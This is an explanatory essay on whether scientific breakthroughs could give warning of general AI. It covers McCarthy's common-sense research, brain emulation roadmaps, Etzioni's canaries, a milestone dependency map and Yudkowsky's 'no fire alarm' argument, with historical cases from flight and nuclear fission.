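# Conceptual breakthroughs as warning signs of general AI, and what replaced them

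## Why was a scientific breakthrough expected to give warning of general AI?

General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Narrow AI handles a single kind of task, such as playing chess or translating text. Some definitions of general AI are stricter. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, required behaviour at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) required human level or better in every cognitive domain.

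John McCarthy (2004), who coined the term "artificial intelligence", noted in lecture slides that Alan Turing was probably the first to pursue human-level AI, in 1947, and that all the early workers in the field shared that goal. For decades afterwards, many researchers expected a scientific discovery to come before general AI, such as how the brain's cortex computes or how to represent everyday knowledge in a computer. They expected that everyone else would then have years to prepare.

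A milestone is a specified scientific or technical achievement that people can recognise when it happens, such as Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997. A milestone or a measurement becomes a signpost when people take it as a sign that general AI is getting close. Deep Blue was a poor signpost because it could only play chess. A conceptual signpost is a new scientific understanding, rather than a measured ability or an amount of computing. Warning time is the time between a recognisable sign and the arrival of what it signals. The forecasting researchers Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock recommended that people who write scenarios of the future attach "clear diagnostic signposts" to them, so that policymakers can tell which scenario they are moving towards. Luke Muehlhauser passed on this advice in a 2013 analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

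Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical structures loosely inspired by the brain. A network contains many simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes a result on to other units. Adjustable numbers called parameters control how each unit does this. The National Science and Technology Council compared parameters to knobs on the front of a box. During training, a program sets the parameters automatically by repeatedly running the network on a large body of examples, scoring the results, and adjusting the parameters to improve the score.

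Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scaling means improving models by using more compute, data and parameters with broadly the same method. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and Levin and Maas estimated that its training compute cost about $12 million. Engineers can scale a network without knowing how it arrives at its answers. The council observed in 2016 that every number inside a trained model can be inspected, but that there may be too many for anyone to interpret.

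### The argument from understanding to notice

Few people wrote the expectation out in full. Its parts lie scattered across half a century of memoranda, lectures and policy reports. Assembled, they make an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how intelligence works.
2. People must understand a thing before they can build it.
3. New understanding arrives as published science.
4. Turning the science into a working machine takes years.

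Therefore the world will have years of notice before general AI arrives.

Premise 1 had the widest support. John McCarthy wrote in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memorandum on government funding of the field, that no one understood intelligence well enough to plan a development programme with a substantial chance of producing it by a given time. He guessed that the problem was about as hard as designing the DNA of an artificial animal that would have chosen properties and breed true. More than forty years later, the researchers whom the White House consulted similarly said that many deep questions remained unanswered and that there was no clear path to general AI. Just after the release of GPT-3, Levin and Maas still thought it broadly unclear which brain mechanisms underlie human general intelligence.

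The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which the history of the atomic bomb seems to support. Levin and Maas argue that even if the US government had spent 40% of national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody could yet break the problem into pieces, such as isotope separation and explosive lenses, that separate teams of engineers could work on at the same time. By 1942 physicists could, and more money then sped up the work. McCarthy saw AI similarly. In his 2004 slides, he said that computers a thousand times faster, more hand-written facts and bigger neural networks would not reach human level, and he thought that fundamental new ideas were most likely necessary.

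Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a more careful version of the premise in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. In its account, the software for human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought duplication would also require understanding, because even a good scan is useless to someone who does not know how the scanned parts behave. He also expected brain science to get harder as it advanced, because each level of understanding would reveal a more complicated one. Building from scratch does not obviously require a theory of intelligence, but Allen set that route aside because AI research seemed far from the goal and unlikely to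 speed up. AI Impacts replied that such qualitative remarks about slow progress could not show that the field would miss a particular date.

McCarthy himself allowed an exception to premise 2. In the same 2004 slides, he wrote that if the approach based on logic ever succeeded, people would by then understand how to represent the information a machine needs to achieve its goals. But he conceded that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance "without the understanding". He mentioned this in only one sentence of a long list of problems he wanted logicians to solve, but the exception is serious because natural evolution had already produced human intelligence with no theory to guide it.

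Premise 3 described how the field worked at the time. In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council reported that academics and commercial laboratories did most of the basic research and regularly published their findings. It added that monitoring progress might become harder if competition made the laboratories more secretive. Nuclear physics had made a similar shift towards secrecy, from open journals in the 1930s to a secret wartime project.

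Some figures supported premise 4. Researchers told the White House that major advances in computer science had historically taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. A government in a hurry could move faster. Levin and Maas call the period when the main theory is in place and a very large engineering effort could finish the job a "runway". The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took about three and a half years, and the Apollo moon programme took about eight. Each consumed about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to some $80 billion a year in 2020. McCarthy joked in 1978 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins", two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes this as a resigned admission. In the joke, most of the difficulty lies in the science, and the remaining engineering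 job is smaller, though still expensive.

Premise 4 could also fail. Levin and Maas describe a case in which the hardware and most of the software already exist, and one last discovery, which takes very few resources to apply, makes them work together as general AI. There would then be almost no warning. They thought this would be surprising because the most comparable big projects had all needed large-scale engineering.

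The argument didn't require knowing when the breakthrough would come, which was a large part of its appeal. McCarthy's forecast for human-level AI was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." MIRI's analysis illustrated the same point with a story about the mathematician David Hilbert. In the early 1920s Hilbert reportedly told an audience that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental. The order turned out to be the reverse. The transcendence of 2 to the power √2 was proved within a few years, Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote in 2013. If insights are that hard to predict, nobody can say when a theory of intelligence will appear. But the warning period would start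 when the theory appeared, so someone who had no idea of the date could still expect to be warned in time.

### What the notice was for

How far away general AI is affects what people should do about it now. In a 2009 conversation that Muehlhauser quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years was more reasonable. Preparation is urgent if Yudkowsky is right, but if Aaronson is right it can wait for many generations while people work on other problems first. People would not have needed to settle this disagreement if they could have waited for a reliable warning sign.

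The first decision that depended on this expectation was when to begin safety work, meaning research on how to keep a very capable AI under human control. In a 1973 memorandum, McCarthy argued that little could or should be done yet, because the technology for control "should be based on increased understanding of the mechanisms of intelligence". On this view, the breakthrough would provide both the warning and the knowledge that safety researchers needed, so starting early would gain very little. The idea of waiting for a sign was still current when *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarised an article that proposed "canaries", early-warning achievements named after the birds miners once carried to detect gas, to help people judge "when we ought to start paying attention" to the risks of AGI.

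Waiting makes sense only if the remaining time is long enough to do the work. Toby Ord's 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project considered how the value of work on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, depends on when people do it. The further off a danger is, the more likely efforts to address it are to be misdirected, which favours later work. But there are also reasons to start early. A field's direction gets harder to change as the field matures, a research community takes time to grow, and some problems have steps that must be done in sequence, however many people work on them. Ord recommended putting more effort over the next decade into setting the field's direction and building the capacity to do the work. Five years' warning might be enough for a crash programme of experiments, but far too little to train the people who would run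 it.

The U.S. National Science and Technology Council concluded that worries about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, should have little effect on current policy. It judged general AI to be at least decades away, and it believed that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. It still wanted to know if the situation changed, so it recommended that a federal subcommittee keep a list of milestones and report on them to senior officials, that the government watch for milestones in other countries, and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one soon.

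Warning of general AI was also supposed to help states reach international agreements, but the breakthrough that provided it could start a race as well. Levin and Maas argue that states find it easy to cooperate while general AI looks remote, because defecting would gain them little in the near future. A visible roadmap would abruptly change this, since each government would see that it could reach general AI by spending enough, and would assume that its rivals had seen the same. They would then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This is a reason to seek agreements before the breakthrough happens. Levin and Maas still wanted shared, public measures of how close the field was, because they thought it more dangerous for states to guess in private.

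The remaining decision was whether to speed up or slow down AI relative to other technologies. The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as when they arrive. MIRI's list of events that might change the pace of AI includes drugs, brain implants and genetic selection that make scientists more effective. More effective scientists might handle general AI more safely, but they might also build it sooner. Delay would also harm people who would have benefited from the technology. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, examines which date would be best for people already alive, not which would minimise the risk to humanity as a whole. Acting on an answer to either question requires some idea of how much time is left before general AI arrives.

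### Length, clarity and visibility

A warning can be good in one respect and useless in another. Three properties matter here, and each depends mainly on a different premise.

The length of the warning, meaning how much time people would have to prepare, comes from Premise 4. The historical figures range from about three and a half years for a wartime effort to 15 or more at the ordinary pace of industry. Whether that is long enough depends on the task, because negotiating a treaty and building a new field of research take different amounts of time.

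Clarity is how reliably the sign distinguishes a world in which general AI is close from one in which it is not. People soon ignore a sign that often gives false alarms. The sign's clarity depends on premise 2. If nobody can build general AI without a theory of intelligence, it must be some years off for as long as no such theory exists. If people can build it without one, the lack of a theory is no evidence of how close it is. People can also wrongly believe that general AI is within reach. Levin and Maas judge that DARPA, the US military's research agency, did so between 1983 and 1993, when it spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, in pursuit of what they regard as general AI.

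Visibility is about who can see the sign. Under premise 3, a breakthrough would appear in a journal or at a conference, where rival companies, governments and the public could all read about it, though most would need experts to explain it. If laboratories stop publishing, outsiders have to infer what insiders know from how those insiders act. Levin and Maas suggested watching for a laboratory that suddenly seeks and attracts far more money, or a government that abruptly becomes nationalistic about AI research. When they applied this test in 2020, no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, which they took as evidence that the people best placed to know did not believe general AI was within reach.

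## Which milestones were named, and how much notice were they meant to give?

The breakthroughs that researchers named as warning signs of general AI changed over the decades. The early candidates were scientific theories, such as an account of common sense that a computer could use. Later ones were mostly abilities, such as driving a car or learning continuously from new data. Hardly anyone said how many years' notice a milestone would give, so usually the only guide is what its proponents expected to happen next.

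### Common sense

Early AI programs could reason about toy blocks on a table, but they lacked everyday knowledge, such as that a dropped cup falls or that a dead man stays dead. Knowledge representation is the branch of AI that studies how to write such knowledge in a form a computer can reason with. McCarthy (1998), in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, named representation and reasoning among the problems AI still had to solve to reach human level, whichever method researchers preferred.

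The best-known obstacle was the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a program has a logical description of a room, and a robot paints a chair red. The program can use a rule about painting to deduce the chair's new colour, but not that the chair is still in the same place or that the lamp is still on. With 100 actions and 100 properties, a programmer would need close to 10,000 extra rules to state everything that each action leaves unchanged. People assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

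That assumption is hard to write into ordinary logic, where adding premises never overturns a conclusion. People often withdraw common-sense conclusions when they learn more. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will suppose that Tweety can fly, then drop the idea on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. McCarthy and others developed "nonmonotonic" logics that allow this. By 2004 McCarthy judged that his notation for actions and events had "significantly solved" the frame problem, though it still had trouble with events that overlap or change continuously. Yet his forecast in the same slides ranged from five to 500 years. So even McCarthy, who had helped pose the problem, got no usable warning from a large advance on it.

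McCarthy thought the deeper difficulty was that there is no limit to what might be relevant. He illustrated this with a physics question that asks a student to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer uses the difference in air pressure between the top and the bottom. But the student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the building's height. A program that contained only the physics its designers had thought of would miss most of these.

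He did propose a way to recognise progress. A human-level system should have what he called elaboration tolerance, meaning that it can take in a new fact without a person having to redesign it. In one old puzzle, missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A program with elaboration tolerance could solve the puzzle, and could still cope after someone added that one of the missionaries can walk on water. McCarthy blamed the weakness of Go programs on another gap, the lack of a good way to split a position into parts and analyse how they interact. (DeepMind's AlphaGo later beat the best human players without such a theory.)

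McCarthy gave no interval between a theory of common sense and a working machine. Even with the right notation, someone would still have to supply the knowledge, and the Cyc project gives some idea of how long people expected that to take. Douglas Lenat, who believed that AI programs failed mainly because they knew too little, started Cyc in 1984 at an industry research consortium in Texas and planned it as a ten-year effort. His staff wrote everyday facts and rules into a logical database by hand, and he hoped the program would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Reaching that point would have been a fairly clear milestone, preceded by a decade of visible work, but the hand-coding continued long after the ten years were up. McCarthy, who had ruled out simply adding more such facts, still listed as an open question what people must build into a system before it can learn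 from books.

### The brain as a model

Other researchers expected the decisive discovery to come from neuroscience, since the brain is the one working example of general intelligence. Regions of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, look much the same whether they handle sight, hearing or touch. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that they all carry out the same basic operation. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, took up the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He argued that the cortex stores sequences of patterns and constantly uses them to predict what comes next. The cortical algorithm would describe this single learning procedure precisely enough for someone to program it.

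Such a discovery might have come with very little notice. If one procedure underlies vision, language and planning, whoever finds it has made most of the scientific progress needed for all three. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, considered a looser version of this idea in a 2014 article for The Conversation. He thought a full understanding of the brain was a very long way off, but that there might be only "a few more basic principles" left to discover. Somebody could then cobble together an AI that borrowed from biology without copying it faithfully, though nobody would know in advance which principle was the last.

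Whole brain emulation would avoid the need for a theory of intelligence. The idea is to copy a particular brain's structure in enough detail to run it as software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap after holding a workshop of specialists in Oxford. They identified three main capabilities:

- **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and image them. Most workshop participants thought this would require a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to trace the thinnest nerve fibres.
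- **Modelling**, which Sandberg and Bostrom call translation. Software turns the images into a working model by tracing each cell, finding its connections and estimating how it responds to signals.
- **Hardware.** A computer runs the model fast enough to be useful, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

To emulate a brain, engineers would need to know how each component responds to its inputs, but not why a patch of cortex is organised as it is. If rhythmic firing across many neurons turned out to matter for thought, for instance, a correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythm without anyone planning it. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that emulation would take very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

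That is slightly too strong, because the roadmap leaves a scientific question unanswered. A program that imitates an old computer can ignore individual electrons, since the machine's logic does not depend on exactly what each one does. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. If brains have a similar cut-off, perhaps at the level of synapses (the junctions between neurons), a model can leave out everything smaller. If they have none, emulation is probably infeasible. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the physicist Richard Jones argued that an emulation would have to go down to the level of molecules, which would make the project infeasible.

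Emulation had an advantage as a source of warning because people could measure how far they were from the goal. Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted it with AI, where they saw no clear way to measure the remaining distance. Their emulation milestones run from a simple animal such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, to an insect or snail, then a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. Some of the tests are concrete, such as training a snail before scanning it and then checking whether the emulated snail remembers what it learned.

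How much warning people would get from this sequence depends on which capability matures last.

| Last capability to mature | What people would see beforehand | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Emulations of larger and larger animals as computers improve | Long, though heavy spending could shorten it |
| Scanning speed | Good scans and working models of small pieces of brain | Depends on how much a government or company will pay |
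| Scanning resolution, image interpretation or models of neurons | Few or no convincing emulations, even though computers are already fast enough | Short |

Brain emulation gives some of its shortest warnings when scientific understanding arrives last, so a scientific discovery can't be relied on to give long notice. If computers are the bottleneck, scientists can already scan and model brains, so each improvement in hardware lets them emulate a larger animal, and the public sees an emulated mouse years before an emulated person. But if the last missing piece is a good model of how neurons behave, computers are already powerful enough for a human brain by the time someone finds that model. A fairly small project could then go quickly from simple animals to people, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that society might have little time to consider the prospect.

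Bostrom made the same point about ordering in his book, and judged that incremental progress could deliver all three technologies by very roughly the middle of the century. A comment in the discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggested that emulation might bring an unusually abrupt jump, because it would be more like stealing a finished technology than improving one step by step. If an advanced civilisation kept its best machines locked up nearby, years of progress in lock-picking would yield nothing until the lock opened.

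It was also doubtful that emulation would come first. The philosophy paper *Everything and More* notes that people had proposed it as the most promising route to human-level AI, but the field's leading researchers disagreed. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46% of respondents from conferences on general AI selected emulation, while none of those from the 100 most cited AI researchers did. If those researchers were right, nobody could judge how close general AI was from the lack of emulated mice. Bostrom expected work on emulation to spill over into brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude copy of a human mind.

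### Missing abilities

Hardware was the easiest part of the brain route to forecast. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power and trends in computing to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought people could learn very little from extrapolating machine speeds. He said in an interview with Aventine that a faster machine just gives you the wrong answer faster. In his view, researchers could use the extra computing power only because they had developed new algorithms.

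Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* made him one of the best-known advocates of preparing for general AI. In an interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he listed four kinds of system that still needed a major breakthrough:

- systems that really understand human language, and do not just appear to;
- systems that manage their own thinking, so that they spend their computation on what is useful;
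- systems that accumulate concepts and theories, and use what they already know to learn new things;
- systems that reason and plan over long periods.

He considered the last the most important. AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of small decisions about muscle movements. People manage because they think at many levels at once. A driver plans the trip, then the next turn, and hardly notices the tiny movements that keep the car in its lane. Machines mostly could not create such levels for themselves or move between them.

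Russell called these breakthroughs, but he described what the machines would do and did not say what researchers would have to discover. That made some of them hard to recognise, because two experts could watch the same program answer questions and disagree about whether it understood the questions. McCarthy's puzzle with the extra sentence was a narrower test, but its result was easy to judge.

Russell used an example from physics to warn that breakthroughs "can happen overnight". On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It is somewhat reassuring that nearly twelve years then passed before the first atomic bomb. But Russell thought AI was several breakthroughs away from human level, and no one could use the early ones to predict when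 the rest would come.

Russell gave a rough date for one milestone. In a February 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said that researchers had figured out vision in the 2010s and would probably figure out language in the 2020s, though not perfectly. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he described the likely course of existing methods over the next decade, but called the breakthroughs that would lead to general-purpose AI "much harder to predict".

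Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the warning signs would be much more useful than that. In early 2020 he wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* about the "canaries" that would show superintelligence was near. An online critic reproduced it in full, with replies, in *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”*.

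Etzioni first ruled out two popular candidates, the Turing test and victories at games like Go. In the Turing test, a person converses with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. He thought a machine that passed would show that human-level AI had already arrived, so the test came too late to be a warning. He thought game victories came too early, because human engineers had framed the problem and designed the solution, and they needed years more work to adapt a success to the next task.

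Etzioni proposed four canaries that fell in between. The first was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. For example, a teenager who wants more independence might decide to learn to drive, sign up for lessons, notice that parallel parking is going badly and practise it. He argued that machines did only the last part of such a process, the statistical calculation, after people had chosen the goal and prepared the data. The second canary was a self-driving car as good as a human driver, including in rare situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the road. The third was an AI doctor that could interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues, as well as read scans. The fourth was a limited Turing test, which a voice assistant such as Alexa would pass by holding a substantial conversation on a rich topic.

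Only the first of these milestones resembles a conceptual breakthrough. The others are measured abilities, which a company might achieve without learning anything new about how intelligence works. Such abilities were easier for outsiders to see, since anyone can ride in a car or talk to Alexa.

Etzioni claimed that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. The critic largely accepted the canaries but rejected the claim about time. The *Response* argues that if a machine could do all of a doctor's job, human-level AI would not be far away, and Etzioni had himself presented the canaries as signs that it was close. The critic compared his advice to waiting for a local outbreak before funding the agencies that prepare for pandemics. Etzioni did not estimate how long the interval would be or argue that it would be long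 enough. His reassurance also depended on the remaining safety work being fairly simple, while the critic thought it might take many years.

A reader's comment under the *Response* pointed out that AI was already making progress on one of the signs. Etzioni had told Alexa that his trophy would not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and Alexa could not work out what to do. Questions that depend on what "it" refers to in such a sentence are called Winograd schemas. The commenter reported that GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had raised the best machine score on them from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Another reader doubted that a human-level score would mean much, because developers can tune a system to a test with such a rigid format, whereas an expert free to ask anything would be much harder to satisfy.

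### A map of dependencies

Etzioni picked his canaries by his own judgement. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for finding them. They were dissatisfied with surveys of when experts expected AI to reach some level, because the answers varied widely and did not show why the experts disagreed or what would change their minds. They defined a canary as a milestone that many later milestones depend on, so progress on it suggests that more will follow.

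The method starts with researchers collecting milestones from experts. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B wherever progress on A would allow further progress on B. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or for bottlenecks that block progress towards something important. Cremer and Whittlestone gave many-layered neural networks and stochastic gradient descent, a way of training them, as past examples. These advances arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

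For the first step they used Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. She had asked them what mainly prevented current machine learning from reaching high-level machine intelligence. Cremer and Whittlestone define this as matching an average adult on the main cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks, a somewhat lower bar than general AI. They treated overcoming each limitation as a milestone that the field would have to reach. If experts said that machines lacked common sense, for example, acquiring it became a milestone.

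The list has 34 entries, among them causal reasoning, grammar, learning from small amounts of data, and object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when out of sight). Thirty-three describe something a machine would be able to do. The exception is interpretability, which requires people to understand what happens inside a network. The list gives human understanding a smaller role than McCarthy did seventeen years earlier, when he hoped that researchers would reach human-level AI by understanding how to represent knowledge.

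Flexible memory shows how a milestone becomes a canary. Cremer and Whittlestone describe it as the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, reuse and update. One arrow leads into it, from compact representations, because a system cannot efficiently store raw images and sounds and must first compress them into something more abstract. Five arrows lead out:

- **Reinterpretation.** To revise an old conclusion in light of new information, a system has to retrieve and alter what it stored.
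- **Learning from changing data.** As new data arrives, the system must be able to find and modify the old.
- **Continual learning.** The same holds for a system that keeps learning over a long period.
- **Coping with difficult environments.** When a reward comes long after the action that earned it, the system must remember what it did.
- **Analogy.** To notice that a new situation resembles an earlier one, the system needs a usable record of the earlier one.

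Solving flexible memory would therefore remove an obstacle to five other abilities, several of which matter for working in the real world. A milestone with no outgoing arrows might be just as difficult, but people would learn little from reaching it about what was coming.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew two more candidates from the map. One was a form of representation that allows variable binding and disentanglement. Variable binding means attaching a symbol to something learned, so that a system that grasps "X gave Y to Z" can apply it to any giver, gift and recipient. Disentanglement means separating an observation into its parts, such as an object's shape and colour, and recombining them. They thought this form of representation would support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. The other candidate was positing unobservables, which means using concepts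 that images don't show directly, such as number or intention. They placed it between forming abstract concepts and reasoning about causes.

Better representations would help make flexible memory possible, so the first of these canaries would probably appear before the second. Someone who saw both should not count them as two independent warnings.

The method is meant to involve a varied group of experts who debate each arrow, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew this map alone, using milestones that experts had supplied, and called it "far from definitive". Some milestones may also overlap. Cremer and Whittlestone noted that variable binding seems closely related to representation, and analogy to applying what one has learned in a new field. Because the method counts arrows, splitting one ability into two can turn the ability before it into a canary. Later research could do the same by adding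 arrows that nobody had foreseen.

They preferred false alarms to missed warnings, so they suggested setting a low threshold for what counts as a canary, even though people would then spend time watching some milestones that turn out not to matter. They also saw a risk that a good map would speed up the technology it was meant to warn of, since it would show researchers which problems to work on first.

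The largest gap is that the map has no timescales. An arrow shows that one advance helps another, but not whether the second will follow in ten weeks or ten years. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that their approach assumes some delay between milestones in which people can act, and that in some cases a canary "could lead to very rapid progress" on the milestones after it. They left adding timescales to future work.

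## Could a conceptual breakthrough ever have given reliable notice?

If John McCarthy was right that general AI depends on fundamental new ideas, each breakthrough would be a step towards it. Whether it would be a useful warning depends on how many steps remain and how long they take. Cremer and Whittlestone's map shows neither.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that there is no "fire alarm" for general AI, meaning that no sign short of a working system would show for certain that it was ten, five or two years away. Part of the essay is about crowd behaviour, such as why people in a room filling with smoke sit still when their neighbours do. The rest is about evidence, and would apply even to people who acted on every good warning they received.

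### Why experts might not see it coming

Yudkowsky starts with inventors who misjudged how close they were. In 1901, two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. In 1939, three years before he ran the first nuclear reactor, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues that a researcher who can't see how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is poor evidence about the date.

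Most people also know less than Wright or Fermi did. A technology arrives when the best-informed group can build it, regardless of what the average researcher knows. An expert outside that group can truthfully report that nobody they know has a solution, even when the leading project is close to finishing one.

Counting the missing pieces doesn't give reliable notice of general AI. To say that it is thirty years off, a forecaster has to know which pieces are missing and how hard each will be to find. Yudkowsky thinks people are unlikely to know this until they have nearly finished the puzzle. The 34 milestones on Cremer and Whittlestone's list are the gaps that experts could name in advance. Some of these milestones may turn out to be unnecessary, and the list can't include a gap that nobody has noticed.

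Researchers also tend to judge how far off general AI is by how hard their work is with today's tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole research community could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. The poll was informal, but it suggests that what researchers find difficult now is a poor guide to what will be difficult a few years later.

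Even after machines reach a milestone, it can be hard to interpret. People don't know in advance how much general intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks machines manage will often be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Deep Blue's victory, for example, showed partly that a machine could play chess without general methods. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were less specific to the game.

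He suspected that many confident forecasts had no model of progress behind them. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that general AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were sure nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Some were asked when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their answer was 121 years. Others were asked the same about every task, and their answer was 44 years. A reader suggested a less damning explanation than guesswork, which was that the first group may have chosen a later date for "all occupations" to be consistent with the dates they had already given for several particular jobs. Even so, the estimates differed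 by 77 years depending on the questions asked.

### Checking the stories about Wright and Fermi

The evidence for Wright's misjudgement is his own recollection, which Great Aviation Quotes traces to a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal. He was joking at his own expense about a conversation from seven years earlier. In a letter of May 1900, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". The fifty-year estimate may have reflected momentary discouragement more than a considered forecast.

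Flight better supports the point about average knowledge. The Wrights flew in December 1903, and by October 1905 they could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. According to American Heritage, the press and public still didn't know of them when they stopped flying that month. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, *Scientific American* did not declare that there could be "no further doubt" of their claims until May 1908. More than four years after the first powered flight, a careful reader of the press could still have thought it was years away.

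The Fermi story comes from Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), and the details change its meaning. Szilard recalls hearing in January 1939 that a uranium nucleus splits in two when it absorbs a neutron (fission). He saw that the fragments should release more neutrons, which might split more nuclei and sustain the reaction. When he and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked Fermi about this, Fermi called it a remote possibility, which he put at "10 per cent". Rabi replied that 10% is not remote when the outcome might kill you.

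Fermi was estimating a quantity that nobody had yet measured, and he was setting up an experiment to measure it. In a later talk, he explained that a slight difference in the number of neutrons could have determined whether a chain reaction was possible. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons after a single afternoon's work, and Fermi's own experiment soon confirmed them. Fermi had made his low estimate a few weeks before the measurement, and he did not hold to it for the three years until his reactor ran. Yudkowsky also remembered Fermi later saying that useful nuclear power was fifty years off, but had lost the source.

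### From moonshine to the bomb

Szilard's case supports Yudkowsky better than Fermi's does. It began in September 1933 with Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, which Russell used as a warning. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, quotes Rutherford more fully as saying it was moonshine to think of using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He was right, because although his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, so few protons hit their target that the machine used far more energy than it released. In another version of the remarks, which Szilard's editors quote from a biography, Rutherford added that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

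Rutherford was the leading expert, and his assessment of the method he knew was sound. The next day, Szilard thought of a different method, a chain reaction sustained by an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Rutherford's assessment therefore gave no warning of a new idea, even one that came a day later.

But Szilard's insight didn't tell him how close he was either, because he didn't know which element would work. He suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. His 1934 patent application had also mentioned uranium as an unstable element of the general kind required. He wanted to test all 92 elements, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann could not raise the £2,000 this required. After experiments on indium led nowhere, Szilard gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent.

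Szilard had spent five years looking for a chain reaction, and he gave up in the same month that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, discovered fission, which made one possible. Physicists had been bombarding uranium with neutrons since 1934, yet *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) calls the result "totally unexpected". Szilard cancelled his withdrawal by telegram on 26 January. The evidence for this part of the story is dated letters rather than anyone's memory of a conversation.

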